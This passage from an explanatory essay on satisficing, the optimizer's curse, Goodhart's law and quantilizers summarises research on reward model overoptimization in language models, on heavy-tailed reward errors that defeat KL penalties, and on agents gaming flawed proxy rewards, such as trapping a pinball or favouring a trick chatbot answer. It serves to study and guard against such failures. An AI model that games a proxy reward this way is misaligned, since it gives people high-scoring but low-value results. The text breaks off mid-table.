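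Long and colleagues tested their method on choosing investments and planning production. According to Ramachandra and colleagues, the method outperformed distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which maximizes the worst expected value over a set of plausible distributions. Sim, Tang and colleagues (2025) have since extended robust satisficing to handle errors in estimated parameters.

### Meeting several requirements at once

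Using a single threshold means assuming that one score captures everything of value. Simon also considered outcomes with several components, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, or the payoffs to different members of a group. He counted an outcome as satisfactory if every component reached its own threshold.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, develop a more general version for AI agents. The user gives the agent an *aspiration set*, a region in which its expected results must fall. If f(x) lists the results of x on each criterion, the condition is

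E[f(x)] ∈ 𝓔,

where the region 𝓔 is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. One of their examples is an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most €1 each. The user doesn't have to say how many apples an orange is worth, and an agent that bought a thousand apples would fail.

An agent usually has to take many actions before it knows the final result. Before each one, Dima and colleagues' algorithm works out a new aspiration set for each state the action might lead to. It chooses these sets so that, if the agent meets them all, its expected results will still fall within the original region. This guarantee depends on having the correct probabilities of reaching each state.

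Many courses of action will usually satisfy the aspiration, and the researchers use this freedom to make the agent safer. For instance, it can favor actions that keep results predictable or that resemble what people do in similar tasks. The researchers recommend that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely, rather than maximize these safety criteria too.

Suppose the council wants an expected average of at least 68 and at least a 90% chance that the actual average reaches 60. A meets only the first requirement, with an expected average of 70 and a 75% chance of reaching 60. B meets only the second, because it is certain to reach 60 but has an expected average of 67.5. A lottery that picks A with probability p and B otherwise has an expected average of 67.5 + 2.5p and a 1 − p/4 chance of reaching 60, so any p between 0.2 and 0.4 meets both requirements.

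Such a mixture might make sense for an agent that makes thousands of similar choices, but the town will build only one network, and whichever it builds will fail one of the council's requirements.

### Where the threshold comes from

Raising the threshold from 60 to 68 switches the choice from B to A, although nothing about the town has changed. A council that already favored one network could choose a threshold that selects it.

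Sometimes there is an independent reason for a particular threshold. Saday and colleagues use the example of people with type 1 diabetes, who estimate the carbohydrates in a meal to decide how much insulin to take. It is hard to say how large their errors will be, but doctors already have a range of blood glucose levels they consider safe. The council would have a similar reason to use 60 if the national government withdrew funding from any network that averaged less. Without a consequence like that, it is hard to see why the difference between 59 and 61 should matter more than the difference between 61 and 63.

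The council could also set the threshold as a percentage of the best expected value on the estimate, which is 70 here. Long and colleagues describe this as giving up some optimality to withstand more uncertainty. The percentage makes the possible loss clear, but the council must still decide how much loss to accept. Under chance satisficing, it would choose B if the threshold were 90% of the best expected value and A if it were 97%.

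Ramachandra and colleagues mention choosing the target by cross-validation, which means trying several targets on part of the data and keeping the one that works best on the rest. This requires data on how similar choices turned out, which a council planning one bus network may not have.

Simon suggested that people's thresholds rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. He also worked out the best threshold for someone selling a house. The seller should accept any offer above the price she could expect if she refused it and acted optimally from then on. If tomorrow is the last day to sell, and the offer will be either $14,000 or $20,000 with equal probability, she should accept anything over $17,000 today. This threshold is not arbitrary, but calculating it takes nearly complete information about the probabilities of future offers, as Simon points out,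 and someone with that much information has less need to satisfice.

A threshold can also depend on the other options available. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, in which analysts simulate many possible futures and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. One study compared carbon taxes with and without subsidies for new technology, starting from 1,611 combinations of assumptions. Analysts using this method usually define "reasonably well" by *regret*, the shortfall from whichever option would have been best in that future. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small the regret should be.

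If the council allowed a regret of up to 10 points, it would choose A. A is never more than 8 points behind B, whereas B is 13 points behind A when s is 0.10. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, partly by analogy with approval voting. They also argue that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe, because runaway warming that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it.

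None of this gives the council a single correct threshold, but the council can report how much its choice of network depends on the threshold it used. Under chance satisficing, B wins at any threshold above 58 and up to 66. The networks then tie up to 67.5, and A wins from there to 82. If everyone on the council would set the threshold between 59 and 65, they don't need to agree on the exact number.

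### Dominated options, and maximizing by another name

Suppose a planner proposed a third network that gave every resident 2 points less than B. B would *dominate* it, meaning that the third network would never be better and would sometimes be worse. But with a threshold of 57, both networks would pass at every possible value of s, so neither chance satisficing nor robust satisficing would give the council a reason to prefer B.

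Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this is mainly a problem for Slote, who thinks that reaching the threshold is enough to make a choice permissible. A robust satisficer can treat reaching the threshold as necessary but not sufficient, and then use other grounds, such as dominance, to choose among the options that pass.

The reply succeeds, but it then matters which other grounds the council uses. Removing dominated options at a threshold of 57 still leaves A and B. If a council using chance satisficing then chose the one with the higher expected average, it would build A, as a maximizer would. The threshold would affect the result only if it excluded A.

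The objection that robust satisficing is a kind of maximizing is partly right. Schwartz and colleagues admit that their chooser is "still trying to maximize something", namely confidence in a good enough outcome. Chance satisficing is even closer to ordinary maximizing. If reaching the threshold has utility 1 and missing it has utility 0, the option most likely to reach the threshold also has the highest expected utility.

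Mogensen and Thorstad answer that robust satisficing is maximizing only in a shallow sense. A simple way to choose between two options is to list the relevant considerations and take the option that is better on more of them. This maximizes a count, but psychologists regard it as a shortcut people use instead of maximizing utility. A rule maximizes in the sense that matters only if it maximizes expected utility as the chooser would ordinarily measure it, and robust satisficing doesn't.

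That answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it doesn't show that robust satisficing avoids the practical dangers of maximizing. A chooser who searches thousands of options for the one with the highest estimated chance of passing may well find one whose chance is overestimated. Stopping at the first option with an estimated 90% chance would involve less searching and so leave less room for this error.

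A critic might instead suggest building caution into the utility function and maximizing the result. The council, for example, could penalize variance. Schwartz and colleagues reply that the penalty would depend on estimates that could also be wrong. The variance of A's average is 72 if the council gives s = 0.10 and s = 0.40 probabilities of 1/4 each, but only about 29 if it gives them 1/10 each. They would therefore set a threshold for the adjusted utility and ask how wrong those estimates could be before an option fell below it. To avoid repeating this process forever, the chooser has to decide at some point what she knows and what she doesn't.

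### Whether robust satisficing needs probabilities after all

Robust satisficing is supposed to work without probabilities. But saying that one option succeeds in a wider range of cases than another requires a way to measure that range. With a threshold of 60, A passes in two of the council's three cases. Ranking options by this count is equivalent to giving each case a probability of 1/3. The count also depends on which cases the council lists. If it added s = 0.30 and s = 0.35, A would pass in four cases out of five, although the council would have learned nothing about the town.

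Mogensen and Thorstad trace this problem to earlier work. In a 1972 paper, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta measured the robustness of a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes it left open. They acknowledged that this was equivalent to giving the outcomes equal probabilities and maximizing expected utility, with acceptable outcomes worth 1 and the rest worth 0.

If the council isn't sure that 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 are the right probabilities, it could count probability distributions instead of values of s. A's *expected* average reaches 60 unless the probability of s = 0.40 exceeds that of s = 0.10 by more than 5/6. If the council gives equal weight to every way of dividing probability among the three values, A passes under about 98.6% of the distributions and B under all of them. B still wins, but A now looks almost as safe.

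Giving weights to distributions looks like assigning probabilities to probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss an objection from the statistician Leonard Savage, who argued that such probabilities reduce to ordinary ones. Suppose the council thinks the correct probability of s = 0.40 is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. Then its overall probability for s = 0.40 is 0.25, and it could have used that number to maximize expected utility.

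Mogensen and Thorstad could reply that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the distributions is correct. Some philosophers think that weak evidence doesn't support any single distribution, and that the right response is to hold the whole set. If they are right, a measure of how much of the set favors an option is not the probability that the option will succeed.

They aren't sure this reply is persuasive, since researchers who use these methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist. They also accept that the reply doesn't work when the chooser is counting possible states of the world, because exactly one of those is true. The minority in the bus town has one actual size, so a council that counts values of s can't use the reply.

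Schwartz and colleagues have a better defense, because they measure robustness by distance instead of counting. They say that one college is more robust than another if more professors could leave before it became unacceptable, and that this comparison doesn't require the probability that any of them will leave. Likewise, the council doesn't need probabilities to compare A and B at a threshold of 60. B can withstand every error that A can, and more, so it is more robust however the council measures errors.

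The defense is weaker when options fail in opposite directions. Suppose network C gives each majority member 57 and each minority member 77, for an average of 57 + 20s. C reaches 60 as long as s is at least 0.15, so it tolerates an error of 0.10 below the estimate, while A tolerates 0.125 above it. A is more robust in absolute terms. But C is more robust in proportional terms, because A fails when the true share is more than 1.5 times the estimate, while C fails only when the estimate is more than 1.67 times the true share. To choose between these measures, the council has to decide which error to worry about more, and it is hard to see how it could do that without considering which is more likely.

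## Why the highest-scoring option tends to disappoint

The highest-scoring option tends to have a score that is too high. This happens even if each score is as likely to be too low as too high, because an error that raises an option's score also makes that option more likely to be chosen. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

### How selection inflates the winning score

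Suppose a council compares 100 plans. Each plan's true value is a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each plan's score is its true value plus an error drawn independently from the same distribution. The scores are unbiased because the errors average zero for any given plan.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Half the variance in the scores comes from the true values and half from the errors, so a plan's true value is on average half its score. The winning plan's true value therefore averages about 1.77.

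The effect occurs even when all the options have the same value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's example of three options that are all worth 0. If the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the highest score averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

Real differences between the options reduce the effect, because the best option more often gets the highest estimate without a favorable error. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The 0.54 figure comes from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper, which had reported 0.22.

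There is a short proof that unbiased scores can never understate the winner on average. Let W be the option with the highest score and T the option with the highest true value. Then

score(W) − value(W) ≥ score(W) − value(T) ≥ score(T) − value(T).

The first step holds because no option is worth more than T, and the second because no option scores higher than W. The last quantity averages zero because T's score is unbiased and errors don't affect which option is T, so the first quantity must average zero or more.

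The effect can matter even with two options. Suppose the true minority share in the bus town is 0.25 and the council surveys 17 residents. The council will choose network A if at most four belong to the minority, and B otherwise. On average, the survey will overstate the chosen network's average utility by about 3 points, which is more than A's true lead of 2.5. A survey of 1,000 residents would reduce the overstatement to about 0.01 points. Using one survey for both networks helps a little, since an error that raises both scores has less effect on which one wins.

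Auction bidders face a version of the same problem, the *winner's curse*, because whoever most overestimates an item's value is likely to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the curse to overfitting in machine learning, where a model does better on the data used to fit it than on new data.

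### When disappointment is harmless

In the example with 100 plans, the council should still choose the plan with the highest score. Its true value averages only half its score, but a plan chosen at random would average 0. The best plan is worth about 2.51 on average, but the scores aren't accurate enough to identify it reliably.

Satisficing would reduce the disappointment but make the outcome worse. If the council took the first plan that scored at least 1.5, the chosen plan's score would average 2.23 and its true value would average 1.11. The shortfall would be 1.11 points instead of 1.77, but the town would get a plan worth 0.66 points less.

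The curse still causes problems if the council bases its budget on the winning score. It also affects the choice itself if some scores are less reliable than others, or if very high scores are signs that something has gone wrong.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that selecting on a proxy can weaken the proxy's connection to the goal.

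In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing a high score also means choosing a favorable error, as in the 100-plan example. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection leads to unusual cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better may give its highest scores to answers that are far too long.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the proxy breaks its connection to the goal. A council might notice that districts with more bus shelters have happier passengers and build shelters everywhere, although frequent buses cause both. In the *adversarial* kind, other people respond to the measure. For example, residents might exaggerate their needs in a survey they know will decide the route.

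A proxy can also fail without any measurement error if it leaves something out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which limited resources have to cover several goods and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximizing the proxy eventually drives the uncounted goods to their lowest possible level, because any resources still going to them could raise the proxy instead.

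In one of Neth's examples, true value is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. If a planner starts at x = 3 and y = 3 and maximizes x alone, x rises to about 4.25 and y drops to 0, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If the planner started at x = 2 and y = 2, the same policy would raise the total from 4 to about 4.25.

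Neth concludes that maximizing a proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing if some good that the proxy omits is currently above its minimum and losing it entirely would outweigh any gain elsewhere. In this model, the goods can be different people's well-being. A survey that missed the residents of the side streets would be such a proxy, and a council that optimized hard enough for it would leave them with no buses.

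### Why rare, large errors are worse

When errors follow a bell curve, an option with a higher score is still a better choice than one with a lower score. This can stop being true if a few scores contain very large errors. Suppose 99% of the council's plans have errors with a standard deviation of 1, as before, but someone mistyped the data for the other 1%, giving them errors with a standard deviation of 10.

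| Score | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 0.34 |

A plan that scores 4 is most likely an ordinary plan with a good value and a lucky error. An ordinary plan is so unlikely to score 6 that a typing mistake is the better explanation, and a mistyped score provides almost no information about the plan's value.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that heavy-tailed errors in the score can make the KL penalty, which developers use to keep a language model close to its reference model, ineffective. The tuned model can earn a very high average score by occasionally giving an answer that is scored far too high, while otherwise behaving exactly as before.

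For example, suppose the reference model's answers score above any large number t with probability 1/t². If the tuned model gives answers scoring above 1,000 in an extra 1% of cases, its average score rises by at least 10, at a KL distance of about 0.08. It could get at least the same increase by giving answers that score above 100,000 in 0.01% of cases, at a distance of only about 0.001. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, raising the average by 10 would require a distance of at least 50.

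Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, yet have no more true value than that model. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the KL penalty works, and weakening it lets true value rise as high as it can go.

Reward models from around 2024 seem to have had light-tailed errors, which is the safe case. When Kwa and colleagues used one to score 16,000 chatbot answers, the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. A test of the same model on random text was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value, so their reassuring result may not apply even when the tails are light.

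### The Bayesian reply

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about an option's value instead of as the value itself. The chooser begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over how valuable such options usually are, and updates it on the score. If true values and errors both follow bell curves and the errors average zero, the expected true value is

prior mean + (score − prior mean) × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

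In the 100-plan example, the prior mean is 0 and both variances are 1, so the council should halve every score. This removes the disappointment, because the council now expects 1.77 from the winner and gets that on average. The same plan still wins, since halving doesn't change the order of the scores.

The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one plan scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and another scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The noisy plan's expected true value is 3/5, or 0.6, and the reliable plan's is 1.5/1.25, or 1.2. A council that compared the raw scores would choose the noisy plan, even though its expected true value is half that of the reliable plan.

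Scores are often less reliable for some groups than for others, because surveys reach more people in some groups. *Decision System Engineering* points out that a fixed pass mark on raw scores admits too many candidates from the group with noisier scores, and that these candidates are worse on average than the others it admits. A Bayesian evaluator tends to favor the other group instead, because shrinking noisy scores toward the average leaves fewer of them above a high pass mark.

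If beliefs are correct, choosing the option with the highest expected value avoids systematic disappointment for any pattern of errors, because each expected value already accounts for how misleading the option's score might be. In the example with typing mistakes, a council that knew how common and how large the mistakes were would prefer a plan that scored 4 to one that scored 6. However, *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction to a winning score for estimating the winner's value can differ from the best one for minimizing regret.

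### What happens when the beliefs are wrong

The AI researcher Abram Demski objected that nobody has the correct beliefs that this argument requires. A team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, an online research program, developed the objection in its *AISC team report*. The team agrees that maximizing expected utility is the best policy for an agent with ideal beliefs. But real agents have to approximate, because good priors are hard to specify and exact updating takes too much computation. An expected value calculated from approximate beliefs is a proxy, so an agent that maximizes it can run into Goodhart's law again.

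Suppose the council believes the noisy plan's error variance is 1, when it is really 4. It then expects 1.5 from that plan and 1.2 from the reliable one, so it makes the same mistake as a council that used raw scores. Any assumed variance below 1.5 would lead to this mistake. If the council maximizes over thousands of plans, it will also tend to pick those whose reliability it has most overestimated.

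The mistake can be much worse when large errors are possible. A council that didn't know about the typing mistakes would expect a plan scoring 6 to be worth 3, but its expected value is 0.34. In one of the AI Safety Camp team's simulations, some actions have scores that are almost unrelated to their true value. An agent with only an estimate of the right beliefs still does worse because of these actions, even though its beliefs are useful for the others.

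The council could add another layer of uncertainty by assigning probabilities to different error variances, but those probabilities could be wrong too. The team suspects that further layers add little, since the original beliefs were already supposed to include everything the agent knew.

Checking past predictions can correct some of these mistakes. If plans with scores around 3 have usually turned out to be worth 1, the council can lower its expectations for the next plan with a similar score. But a maximizer looks for very high scores, which are rare, so the council will have little experience of them.

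The council can choose badly by maximizing expected value even if it gives the town's true preference a substantial probability. Suppose that probability is 40%, and a mistaken alternative has 60%. One plan is worth 0 on the true preference and 100 on the alternative, so its expected value is 60. Another is worth 90 on the true preference and 30 on the alternative, so its expected value is 54. The council will choose the first plan, even though it is worthless to the town.

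### When maximizing is harmless anyway

AI researcher Stuart Armstrong defends averaging over possible utility functions in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. A choice that looks like reckless optimization is sometimes the best one available. Suppose a council has a grant for extra buses, and there is a 51% chance that residents value only evening services and a 49% chance that they value only weekend services. If each extra bus adds the same value, the council should spend the whole grant on evening buses, because splitting the money would lower the expected value.

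This conclusion assumes that value rises in proportion to spending. If value instead grows with the square root of spending, the best plan puts about 52% of the grant into evening buses and 48% into weekend ones. Putting everything into evening buses would then produce about 28% less expected value than the best plan. A council that wrongly assumed constant returns would therefore overoptimize, even if its probabilities were correct.

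Armstrong accepts that Goodhart's law remains a problem if the utility functions leave out an important variable or misrepresent a variable's role, for example by treating something people can't do without as something they would trade for more of another good. Getting the weights somewhat wrong is usually less harmful. He argues that anyone with a good reason to use a more cautious rule should build that reason into the utility functions and then take the average.

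That advice is good when the chooser can say what the danger is, but it is less useful against the omissions Neth describes, because a council that has never heard of the side-street residents can't include them in its average.

### Whether a threshold helps

Chance satisficing can protect the council against noisy scores, but only if the threshold is low enough. If the council's beliefs about the two earlier plans are correct, the noisy plan's true value has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.89, while the reliable plan's has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.45.

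| Threshold | Chance that the reliable plan passes | Chance that the noisy plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The council chooses the reliable plan at a threshold of 0.5, as a Bayesian maximizer would, but at a threshold of 2 it chooses the noisy plan, which is worth half as much on average. Neither plan is likely to reach 2, but the noisy plan has a better chance because its spread is wider. The preference switches at a threshold of 1.8. If the council keeps its threshold at or below the highest expected value, here 1.2, it will never prefer a plan that is both noisier and worse on average.

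A low threshold also makes the choice less sensitive to mistaken beliefs about error variance. If the council thought the noisy plan's error variance was 1 instead of 4, a maximizer would choose that plan. A chance satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 would still choose the reliable plan, because it would put that plan's chance of passing at 0.94 and the noisy plan's at 0.92. The satisficer wrongly chooses the noisy plan only if it believes the variance is below about 0.9, whereas the maximizer does so at any believed variance below 1.5.

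Ben-Haim doubts that the chooser can find a suitable prior, and prefers robust satisficing. For noisy scores like these, an option's robustness is

(score − threshold) / (typical size of error).

If the typical error is 0.5 for the reliable plan and 2 for the noisy one, then at a threshold of 0.5 the reliable plan has a robustness of 2 and the noisy plan 1.25, so the reliable plan also ranks first under this rule. The rule requires only the scores and the relative sizes of the errors.

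But robust satisficing switches to the noisy plan at a lower threshold, 1 instead of 1.8. At 1.4, it selects the noisy plan because that plan's robustness is 0.8 and the reliable plan's is 0.2, even though the noisy plan has only a 19% chance of passing, compared with 33% for the reliable one. Ben-Haim proves that, under certain conditions, more robust options are also more likely to succeed. His examples with bell curves center each option's true value on its score, but the optimizer's curse is a reason to doubt that assumption for an option chosen for its high score. Robust satisficing accounts for the size of the errors, but it doesn't shrink high scores toward the average.

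Heavy-tailed errors cause a different problem for satisficers. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among all actions scoring above a threshold. They prove that if the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, raising the threshold far enough makes the agent do no better than picking at random from all the actions. In the example with typing mistakes, the expected value soon falls as the threshold rises. A random plan scoring at least 3 has an expected value of 1.45, compared with 0.95 for one scoring at least 4 and 0.27 for one scoring at least 5. Quantilizers limit this danger by fixing the fraction of actions they choose from instead of a minimum score.

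### Measuring overoptimization in language models

Researchers can't easily measure how far a reward model departs from what people want, because that would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold score changed.

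One method they used was *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, the gold score was close to

d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n, and d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning,

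where α and β depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks when d is α/(2β). The researchers fitted that formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain the shape of the curves. If the proxy were just the gold score plus bell-curve noise, as in the 100-plan example, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart explains most of the fall, because optimization produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

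Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training earlier and didn't raise the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculate that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy during optimization should delay the fall in gold score, but not remove the part of the loss that comes from ordinary noise.

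The same pattern appears in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge the results and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, re-examined how much more optimization extra data makes possible. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to up to 1,000 prompts. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and used a proxy to pick the best of various numbers of them. They then recorded the highest average gold score each proxy achieved.

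This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. A straight line explained only 57.1% for the smallest. When the researchers made the gold model's choices noisy, changing about a third of the labels, the formula's fit fell to between 95% and 96% for the two smaller proxies. A plain logarithm fit the smallest proxy almost as well, and slightly better with noisy labels, so the evidence that gains slow down sharply is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

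Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the improvement in the gold score. If the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average improvement can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted KL distance, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The calculation resembles the one for 100 plans, because the highest of many bell-curve draws also grows with the square root of a logarithm. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit set by the data by only about 37%. The researchers conclude that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of pM. A smaller K wastes some of the data, while a larger one risks overoptimization.

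The 2022 and 2026 studies each trained their proxies using a single gold model instead of human judgments, so the experiments include estimation uncertainty but no disagreement between people. A developer could stop at the peak of such a curve and still harm a minority if the score the proxy was trained to predict had already averaged away that minority's objections.

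## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the best of a trusted set

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015. They limit how hard an AI system selects on a score, without requiring anyone to know in advance where the score is wrong. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system meant to make money on the stock market. A maximizer would use whichever strategy made the most, even if it crashed the market. A quantilizer could instead pick at random from the most profitable of the strategies that people might plausibly use, few of which cause crashes.

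### How the rule works

A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, which gives each action a a probability D(a), along with a proxy score U(a) and a fraction q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives an exact definition. The chooser ranks the actions by proxy score and works down from the top until their base probabilities add up to q. It then draws one of these actions, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Every action above the cutoff therefore has probability

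Q(a) = D(a) / q.

The action at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains, and everything below it gets none. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions in the base distribution.

MIRI describes quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing. Unlike a threshold, a fixed fraction limits the damage when some scores contain large errors. In the earlier example, where 1% of the council's plans had mistyped scores, those plans make up about 94% of the plans scoring at least 5. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that gave every plan equal base probability would pick a plan with a mistyped score about 4% of the time. Larger errors could not raise that above 10%, because 1% of all plans can make up at most a tenth of the top 10%.

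### Why hidden costs grow by a factor of at most 1/q

Suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative, and its true value is U(a) − c(a). No action is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution, so

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a) / q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side is the base distribution's expected hidden cost multiplied by 1/q. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most ten times the base distribution's, and with q = 0.01 it is at most a hundred times. The proof doesn't require knowing which actions are costly.

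If the base distribution's average hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

(average proxy score under Q) − k/q.

Taylor also proved that no other rule can guarantee more than the best quantilizer. Any rule has some action whose probability it raises most relative to the base distribution, say tenfold. The chooser can't rule out that the whole hidden cost lies on that action, in which case the rule's expected cost is 10k. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same worst case. It also has the highest average proxy score of any rule that never raises an action's probability more than tenfold, because it gives the full tenfold increase to the highest-scoring actions. A rule that uses actions outside the base distribution has no guarantee, since k doesn't limit the cost of those actions.

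This result applies to someone who makes a single choice, knows k and wants the highest guaranteed value. Suppose the proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution and k is 0.05. The guaranteed value is −0.05 with q = 1, about 1.26 with q = 0.1 and −2.33 with q = 0.01, so q = 0.1 is close to ideal. But if k is really 0.2, the guarantee at q = 0.1 falls to about −0.25, slightly worse than imitation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails, because the chooser sees the proxy score rise but not the hidden cost.

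Choosing at random protects the chooser when the errors are in the options a maximizer would pick. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a robot that receives inflated reward readings in the shower. If 100 states have an observed reward of at least δ and at most 5 of them are corrupt, a robot that picks among the 100 at random can expect a true reward of at least 0.95δ, while a maximizer might choose the shower. Randomizing would not help if the corrupt states were placed at random, because all high-reward states would then be equally safe to choose.

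### When it is better to imitate or maximize

The guarantee depends on the proxy not leaving out large benefits. Suppose a base distribution contains two equally likely actions. One has a proxy score of 2 and a hidden cost of 10, and the other has a proxy score of 1 and a hidden benefit of 10. The hidden effects average zero, so the base distribution looks safe. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes the first action, whose true value is −8, while imitating the base distribution yields an average of 1.5.

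Carey works out which rule has the best guarantee under different assumptions about what the proxy omits. In each case, the chooser knows only that the omitted value averages at least −k under the base distribution.

| Possible omissions | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited costs, limited benefits | Quantilizing |
| Limited costs, unlimited benefits | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more |
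| Unlimited costs and benefits | Imitating |

A collective preference measured by average utility doesn't quite fit any of these rows, because a fixed utility scale limits both harms and benefits. Suppose a council's survey misses 5% of residents and utilities run from 0 to 100. The missing residents' outcomes can change the town's average by at most 5 points. If the surveyed residents add over 5 points more to that average under one plan than under any other, the council should choose that plan, even if it leaves the missing residents at 0. The omission can therefore do little harm if the council cares only about the average. Quantilizing is more attractive if the council counts a severe loss to the missing residents as a harm in its own right.

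Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately flawed proxy rewards. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, so the maximizer parked on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey assumed the designer would not want this. The quantilizers learned from people's best-scoring games, drawn from 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball.

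The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only Pinball met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the chooser can draw from the exact base distribution, whereas Carey's systems had to learn an approximation from examples.

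### An example with three answers

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives the example of a chatbot with three possible answers. The proxy score is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward. One answer is good, one is fair, and one is a trick answer that scores well mainly because of the irrelevant feature.

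| Answer | Base probability | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Trick | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks useful, because it correlates positively with acceptability across the answers the chatbot normally gives. But the trick answer has the highest score, so a maximizer always gives it. Gans compares only imitation and maximizing. Adding quantilizers gives these results:

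| Rule | Chance of the trick answer | Average proxy score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
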